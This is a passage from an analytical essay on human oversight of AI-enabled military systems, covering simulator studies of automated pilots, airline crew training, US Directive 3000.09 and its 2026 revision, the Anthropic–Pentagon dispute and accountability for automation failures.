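Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that teaming was not yet feasible as a form of meaningful control, which is hard to reconcile with the case made by Tsamados and colleagues. AI has become much more capable since Van Diggelen and colleagues wrote, but the trust they require grows gradually through working together, and a crew has no such experience with a new model. Both groups agree that neither constant supervision nor a fixed plan is enough when a mission is fast and unpredictable. If the crew cannot meet the requirements of any pattern, it should give the drone less to decide or not send it.

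The patterns come from theories of human awareness and decision-making. They help a commander see what each arrangement requires, but nobody has established how much foresight or understanding is enough.

### A mission specialist and an automated pilot

Researchers at Georgia Tech tested several divisions of authority in a flight simulator. In *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* (Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, 2024), participants played an intelligence analyst aboard an aircraft that flew itself. They had to identify armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels, and the aircraft took damage if it flew within range of the enemy's weapons. The easier missions had 10 ships moving at 5 knots, and the harder ones had 20 moving at 15 knots.

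That paper reports on 28 participants and two versions of the automated pilot. Its companion, *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, covers all four versions and analyses data from 27 participants, 22 of whom had no flying experience. Each participant flew every version at both levels of difficulty.

| Automated pilot | Who decided the route | Who had to avoid enemy weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | The human, who could redirect the aircraft at any time | The human |
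| Collaborative | Both, since the pilot could refuse a request without explanation | The human |
| Collision Avoidance | The human | Both |
| Search Optimization | The human, who could request a better search pattern and accept or reject it | The human |

Participants found the Collaborative pilot by far the most frustrating, mainly because it refused requests without explaining why, but they also rated their own performance highest with it. They liked Collision Avoidance best. According to *Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Mission Collaboration with Autonomous Pilots*, a presentation of the same work, they appreciated keeping full authority over navigation while getting help with the enemy ships. Mental demand, time pressure and effort did not differ significantly between the versions, but all three were higher in harder missions.

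Collision Avoidance used a mathematical safety limit called a control barrier function. For each enemy ship, let

*h* = *d*² − *R*²

where *d* is the aircraft's distance from the ship and *R* is the range of the ship's weapons. The value of *h* is positive when the aircraft is out of range and zero at the edge. The program requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* × *h*

where *α* is a positive number set by the designers. The aircraft may therefore approach quickly from far away, but it must slow its approach as it nears the edge. At each moment, the program chooses the steering command closest to the intended one that satisfies this rule for every ship.

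On hard missions, damage rose with the Waypoint pilot but usually stayed low with Collision Avoidance. Results with Collision Avoidance also varied less from person to person, but missions took longer.

But when several ships closed in, there was sometimes no command that satisfied the rule for all of them. The program gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into enemy range. If participants did not notice and reroute it by hand, it took damage. Agbeyibor and colleagues describe these failures as occasional, but their results show at least five in roughly 27 hard missions with this pilot. Participants who experienced a failure said afterwards that they trusted the pilot less, which was reasonable.

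Collision Avoidance may also have reduced people's awareness of the situation. On hard missions, 70.3% of participants correctly answered a question about the situation after flying with the Waypoint pilot, but only 44.4% did after flying with Collision Avoidance. There was no difference on easy missions. However, each mission had only one question, and the published examples differ between the two pilots. One asks how many enemy ships appeared, while the other asks which quarter of the search area had the fewest, which may have been harder to answer. The same problem weakens the finding that awareness on hard missions was highest with Search Optimization, which had people review the pilot's suggestions. The failures to take over are better evidence that people had stopped watching the aircraft closely enough.

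A follow-up, *Attention-Tunable Safety Barriers for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Specialized Aviation Missions* (Jimenez Cortes, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025), tested a way to reduce the extra time. The 21 participants wore eye-tracking glasses. While they looked at the main display, the program gradually raised *α*, up to 100 times its minimum, so that the aircraft could fly faster and closer to enemy ships. When they looked away, *α* fell and the aircraft flew more cautiously.

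Missions averaged 229 seconds with the Waypoint pilot, 241 seconds with the adaptive barrier (5% longer) and 367 seconds with the standard barrier (60% longer). Both barriers almost eliminated damage, though the ships in this study did not move. Participants reported less workload with the adaptive barrier than with the Waypoint pilot, but more than with the standard barrier.

This impressive gain may have little to do with attention. Jimenez Cortes and colleagues did not test a permanently looser barrier, which might have saved just as much time. Looking at a display is also a poor measure of understanding it. In the earlier study, people looked at the display for longer on hard missions, yet their awareness was worse. An armoured vehicle that took more risks whenever its commander looked at the screen could do so while the commander was thinking about something else.

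### What airlines teach their crews

Airlines have spent decades teaching pilots to work together and challenge each other, in training called crew resource management. Shively and colleagues trace it to accidents in the 1970s in which the aircraft could still fly but the crew failed as a team. One crew ran out of fuel, and another crashed while distracted by a faulty landing-gear indicator. Early courses borrowed personality assessments from business schools, and pilots disliked them. Airlines later concentrated on behaviour that instructors could observe in a simulator.

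One such behaviour is "verbalize, verify, monitor". A pilot says what they are about to do, a colleague confirms that it fits the plan, and both watch the result. In the armoured vehicle, the agent might announce that it will reverse 20 metres to a wall. The commander checks the rear camera and agrees, and both monitor the movement. There is no time for this when a missile is on its way, so a working agreement could allow the agent to reverse immediately, provided that its sensors show nobody behind the vehicle.

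Airlines also teach crews to expect errors, including their own, and to plan for them. Before a mission, the commander might likewise warn that dust is forecast, that the agent sees poorly in dust, and that the gunner should be ready to take over navigation. Airlines train junior pilots to speak up and captains to listen. Shively and colleagues note that an agent will not be afraid to contradict a commander. The commander may still ignore it, however. Shively and colleagues want the human to remain the leader, but they also want the agent to be able to assess people's ideas, for example by estimating the time and risk of the commander's preferred route.

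Shively and colleagues credit this kind of teamwork with contributing to aviation's excellent safety record. The US Navy found that nobody on the cruiser *Gettysburg* challenged a mistake firmly enough, which suggests that warships need such teamwork too. Shively and colleagues propose extending it to agents but did not test the idea. It also has a limit, because two pilots can check each other only if both know how to fly. A gunner who has forgotten how to drive can confirm that the agent said "reverse" but may not be able to tell whether reversing is a good idea.

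### Preparing for the agent to fail

Regular practice without the agent has the most evidence behind it, though much of that evidence is indirect. Airline pilots had more trouble navigating than handling the aircraft, so the vehicle's crew should probably spend less of their practice time on steering than on choosing routes and working out what has gone wrong. Instructors should sometimes switch the agent off mid-task without warning, because real failures can happen at any time. Nobody has established how often such a crew needs to practise.

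The crew also needs a degraded mode, a simpler way of operating that it can manage alone. In the vehicle, this might mean steering by hand with a plain camera and a speed limit, and aiming the gun without the agent's labels. This mode should not rely on the same sensors as the agent, or a single fault could disable both, much as happened on Air France 447.

The Georgia Tech study gives some idea of how well people might perform in a degraded mode. If the collision avoidance failed, the aircraft could sound an alarm and switch to the Waypoint pilot, which leaves avoidance to the human. Participants using the Waypoint pilot did well on easy missions but took more damage on hard ones. They knew from the start that avoidance was their job, so people who had to take it over suddenly would probably do worse.

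A handover should give the person taking over time to understand the situation, which usually takes longer than pressing a button to take control. Where possible, the agent should hand over before it reaches its limits, for instance at the edge of a dust cloud. It should report what it was doing and what needs attention first, and keep the vehicle safe until someone confirms that they have taken over. Research on people who are out of the loop strongly supports the need for time, but this particular procedure is a matter of judgement. The procedure assumes that the agent is still working well enough to follow it. If the agent fails suddenly, a separate, simpler system must keep the vehicle safe until someone takes over.

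A stop control should leave the vehicle in a state that is safe for its situation. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its stop control might put it into a level turn at a safe height. An armoured vehicle that brakes on open ground may become an easy target, so the commander might need one control that halts it and another that sends it back to cover. The gun and the vehicle should have separate stop controls. Releasing a stop control should never resume an old action. In Hawley's account of the second Patriot shooting, this happened when a launcher left standby and immediately fired. Engineers should test all this in a simulator by pressing the control at every stage of a mission, rather than rely on judgement.

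Finally, an army should base the minimum crew size on the work people would have to do if the agent failed. The figures below are invented, and 100% means all of one person's time.

| Task | Agent working | Agent failed, crew keeps fighting | Agent failed, crew withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gunnery | 60% | 80% | 0% |
| Command and radio | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Total | 130% | 270% | 180% |
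| People needed | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Two people are enough while the agent works, but not if the crew must keep fighting without it. The army could add a third person, or accept that a crew of two will withdraw when the agent fails. Relying on withdrawal is reasonable only if it is usually possible and other vehicles can manage without this one.

Agbeyibor and colleagues conclude that automated pilots could allow smaller crews on missions like the one they studied, even with the least trained operators. Their results support this for flights where the automation works. But some participants failed to take over when the collision avoidance stopped working, and crew size should be based on that situation. A better test would make the automation fail on purpose, with crews of different sizes, and measure how many return the aircraft safely.

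## What human oversight do the rules require?

An army that has worked out how many people it needs when the automation fails can ignore the answer unless a rule requires it to act. Most rules on military autonomy require some human role. That role protects people only if the person filling it has time to intervene, enough information to judge the situation and the power to change what happens; otherwise, the rule only ensures that a named person can be blamed.

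### US Directive 3000.09

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It bans no weapon and does not require a human in the loop, though people often take it to mean that a human must approve every shot. The think tank CSIS made the same point about the previous version in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

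Under the directive, an autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once someone has activated it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before entering service. Applied to the armoured vehicle, the rules appear to work like this:

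| What the agent does | Category | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drives the vehicle | None, since it selects no targets | No |
| Marks targets, and the gunner chooses which to fire at | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Chooses targets and fires unless the gunner stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| Shoots down incoming missiles unless the gunner stops it | Operator-supervised autonomous, for defence | No |

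The last exemption exists because incoming missiles leave little time to respond, but it also seems to cover Patriot's automatic mode. A new weapon like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, could therefore enter service without senior review.

Weapons that do not go through the review must still pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and further tests after their software changes. Their displays must show the system's status and make clear how to switch functions on and off. Operators need training in what the system can and cannot do. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. This limit is valuable because it can work when the enemy has jammed the radio.

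The directive is weaker on time. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that people can stop an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If taken seriously, this definition would rule out the veto in the earlier example, because the gunner needed 13 seconds to stop a shot due in 10. But the directive sets no minimum time, no share of errors that operators must catch, and no limit on how many systems one person may supervise.

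It also leaves "appropriate" undefined. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable, since an interceptor and a rifle need different rules, but it is hard to prove that a particular weapon breaks such a flexible standard.

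The categories can also be hard to tell apart in combat. In Just Security's example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific target group, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The directive does not settle whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation. If they may, the drones, rather than the commander, would be determining which tanks fall within the commander's original order.

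Outsiders cannot easily check how the Pentagon applies these rules. Lawfare cites a congressional report that found no weapon was known to have gone through senior review as of 2019. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson declined to discuss the process for any particular weapon. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) wanted the reviews to be transparent and the waivers limited. It also objected that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones too.

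### The revision ordered in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to have been public by early December, so outsiders can assess only the 2023 version.

The memorandum requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and orders standard testing methods and a training curriculum. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", but does not specify whether the correction must come in time. It also calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". This could conflict with the directive's requirement to test changed software, because a new model may change an agent's behaviour in ways unknown to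 both its crew and its testers.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, concerned about a rapid update. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited operators' ability to exercise judgement. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that the Pentagon can rewrite its directive at any time without a vote in Congress. ARI (2026) argued in a letter to the armed services committees that the annual defence bill should fix this.

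Several members of Congress have tried to write firmer rules. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a July bill that would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. The "or" weakens this requirement considerably, because oversight alone might satisfy it. The bill's best provision would require commanders, for the first five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. That would give them independent information, which people lack when they all rely on the same AI cue. However, the bill exempts missile defence, so it would not have covered Patriot.

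The House Armed Services Committee's version of the defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system. Currently, software that proposes targets does not need senior review as long as a person selects each target, however briefly. According to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not ensure control when AI shortens the time available to intervene.

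It is uncertain whether these proposals will become law. The House text gives the Pentagon more discretion than the Senate's, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners want meaningful human control instead of "appropriate" judgement. They point out that the laws of war bind people. Whoever plans an attack must distinguish fighters from civilians, take precautions, and refrain if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Supporters argue that a person can make that comparison only if they know about the particular attack, so nobody may leave the comparison to a machine.

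US officials have replied that the law does not require control of a weapon at every moment. A homing missile steers itself after launch and may kill fewer civilians than a shell aimed by hand. Wood uses similar reasoning to defend weapons that nobody can call back. Both sides want people to make the judgement, but they disagree about how specific it must be and how long before the strike someone may make it.

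The British position is close to the American one. A 2022 Ministry of Defence policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. NATO's principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2021, include the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Neither document sets a minimum time for a person to act, so a system that gives a gunner a working off switch but only two seconds to use it might satisfy both.

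States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014. According to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, a group including the United States, Russia, China and the United Kingdom had consistently resisted negotiating a binding treaty. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed. But the main negotiations work by consensus, so a large majority cannot impose a treaty.

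The UN had hoped for a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by 2026. Just Security reported in the summer that states had not met the core goals, partly because they still disagreed about how to define them. Draft texts have included limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. Those limits would help a commander foresee what the weapon might do, even if nobody could intervene after launch.

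### Stricter rules for civilians

The European Union's AI Act comes closer to describing a useful human overseer. For high-risk systems, which can include software for sorting job applications, Article 14 requires that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it safely. But the act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to the gunner's agent.

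In civil aviation, US and European airlines must generally have at least two pilots on large passenger aircraft. Certification rules also require manufacturers to show that the minimum crew can handle the workload and to consider what happens if one pilot becomes incapacitated. Each pilot must also be able to disconnect the autopilot quickly. The EASA study of reduced crews judged proposals by whether one pilot could be as safe as two.

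To allow for slow reactions, US guidance for testing autopilot faults during cruise has the test pilot wait three seconds after recognising the fault before starting to recover. Three seconds is a reasonable time for taking the controls, but Air France 447 showed that it is far too short for understanding a confusing failure. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist or team up with people and leaves more independent systems for later.

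| Rule | Time to intervene | Information | Power to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only in general terms | Readable displays and training | Operators can deactivate functions, but need not approve each target |
| July 2026 bill | Not specified | Non-AI check of targets for five years | Unclear, since oversight alone might be enough |
| EU AI Act (not military) | Not specified | Must understand limits and output | Can override and stop |
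| Airliner certification | Tests allow for delayed reactions | Must support the crew's tasks | Can disconnect the autopilot |

Armies could adopt the autopilot test without the two-pilot rule. Instructors would introduce a wrong target without warning, measure how long ordinary gunners took to stop the shot, and reject any setting that gave most of them too little time.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

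The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about whether an AI company may limit the military use of a model it supplies. The US Department of Defense has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

On 9 January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy that prioritised speed. The department treated slow adoption as a greater risk than imperfectly aligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend. Hegseth also told the department to require AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Axios reports that tension over these limits followed the use of AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

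In a public statement in late February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that fully autonomous weapons might eventually be critical to national defence. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to power them, and said Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions.

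The government then cut Anthropic off from its contracts and labelled it a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures that month. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while that case continued.

The June memorandum turned much of the government's position into general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, assesses the memorandum, which many regard as a response to the legal battle with Anthropic.

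The government argues, with good reason, that a crew that relies on a model for planning would be in trouble if its maker could withdraw it during a mission, and that voters cannot remove a company's executives. But agencies could guard against withdrawal by keeping a copy of the model and a second supplier, without requiring every supplier to permit every lawful use. Anthropic's best argument was that a model's maker may know of weaknesses that its users have not yet discovered.

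Neither position would have secured much oversight. "Any lawful use" leaves the human role to the directive, which doesn't require a person to approve each target and which the department can rewrite. Anthropic's limit covered weapons that act without a person, but it did not ensure that a person approving targets had enough time or information. The use of AI to help people approve targets is already growing. The department's AI chief, Stanley (2026), told a House committee in May that AI had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours, and described the tools as amplifying human judgement. The figure does not show how long anyone spent judging each target, which an overseer would need to know.

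ARI wants Congress to close this gap by requiring that a human operator approve each target "with enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment". This rule is better than a ban on autonomous firing because it would also cover an officer who approves a long list of suggestions without examining them. To enforce it, Congress or the Pentagon would have to decide how much time is enough for each kind of target.

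### A call to bar untested AI

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), whose members study how people work with machines, sided with Anthropic in March. In its statement *The AI Danger In the Making* (2026), the society urges Congress to ban AI in defence, aviation, healthcare, power systems and transport unless it has suitable safeguards and has passed careful tests.

The society's conditions are unusually specific about what the AI should show people: its goals, current state, next action, performance, and ability to handle the situations ahead. Testers should check whether the AI works and whether people can detect and respond to its errors. It would not be enough for the armoured vehicle's agent to recognise tanks accurately if gunners could not tell when it was wrong. The statement sets no pass marks, though, so Congress would still have to decide how many errors a crew must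 catch.

Some of the society's claims about AI are too sweeping. It says AI cannot yet perform "reliably or competently" in complex situations where lives are at stake. Part of its evidence is a 2024 study of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, but newer models have far surpassed the ones studied. The X-62A dogfights and METR's estimates of the length of tasks models can complete are also hard to reconcile with a general claim of incompetence.

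The claim about reliability is better supported. The society cites Rabanser and colleagues, who tested newer models and still found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, although their tests are weak evidence about agents built to drive or fly. The warning about manipulation is also still supported, since attackers succeeded against even the most resistant model in Gray Swan's November contest.

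The society's strongest point is that AI can make the people who oversee it worse at their job. This point holds even if the AI performs well, so a very capable agent would still need testing with its crew.

### The cost of delay

The opposing argument is that slow approval also kills soldiers. According to the June memorandum, bureaucracy under earlier administrations delayed AI while competitors used it with little regard for human oversight. When Hegseth issued a directive on defences against drones, a spokesperson for the responsible task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

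Just Security describes a Russian drone, the V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence says can find, choose and attack targets without an operator. An army that needed a radio link and a human decision for every shot could lose to such weapons when both sides were jamming each other's radio signals.

An invented example shows when testing is worth the delay. Suppose an army at war loses ten vehicles a month, and a new agent would reduce that to six. Delaying the agent for six months of testing would mean losing 24 more vehicles. Suppose also that the agent might have a hidden fault that would destroy 60 vehicles before anyone fixed it. The six months of testing would save vehicles overall only if there were more than a 40% chance that it would reveal the fault and prevent those losses. A one-month delay would mean losing four more vehicles, so a chance of about 7% would be enough.

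The example supports running short tests for the worst faults during a war, rather than no tests. In peacetime the army loses few vehicles to the enemy, so waiting does much less harm, although it still delays training. The calculation also leaves out civilians and friendly aircraft, which a fault may harm even though they don't benefit from the agent.

In September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address a Pentagon purchasing system that lags behind the technology (Oliverio (2026), *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). The project's leaders plan for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo reported by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Faster purchasing need not weaken oversight, but it will if the Pentagon saves time by cutting tests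 with crews. Those tests are easy to cut because an agent can look finished without them.

### Who answers for a failure?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way an operator may take the blame for an accident involving an automated system, despite having had little control over what happened. This protects the manufacturer and the organisation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Elish's 2019 paper on the idea discusses Air France 447, where attention to the pilots' mistakes could distract from the automation that had shaped their job.

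A 2018 crash in Arizona shows how unevenly blame can be assigned. A self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Federal investigators criticised the safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, but also found that Uber had an inadequate safety culture and had not done enough to prevent complacency. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver had some control, since braking was possible, but Uber had chosen to rely on one person staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving.

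Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. It was fair to clear the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, but someone had approved the system's classification rules and the crew's training.

The law only partly helps hold those people responsible. Directive 3000.09 requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the laws of war. A commander can also be criminally responsible for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but an agent is not a subordinate who can commit a crime. In the case of the scattered tanks, Just Security finds it unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike. A 1988 Supreme Court decision shields many US military contractors from claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications and the contractor disclosed the dangers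 it knew about.

An army could make responsibility clearer by recording, before a mission, who approved the agent's settings and what tests had shown about the crew's ability to supervise it. If gunners need 13 seconds to stop a wrong shot and an officer approves a setting that gives them only 10, the officer should answer for the result. If a gunner has 30 seconds but misses a friendly marking on the display while looking at a phone, much more of the blame belongs to the gunner.
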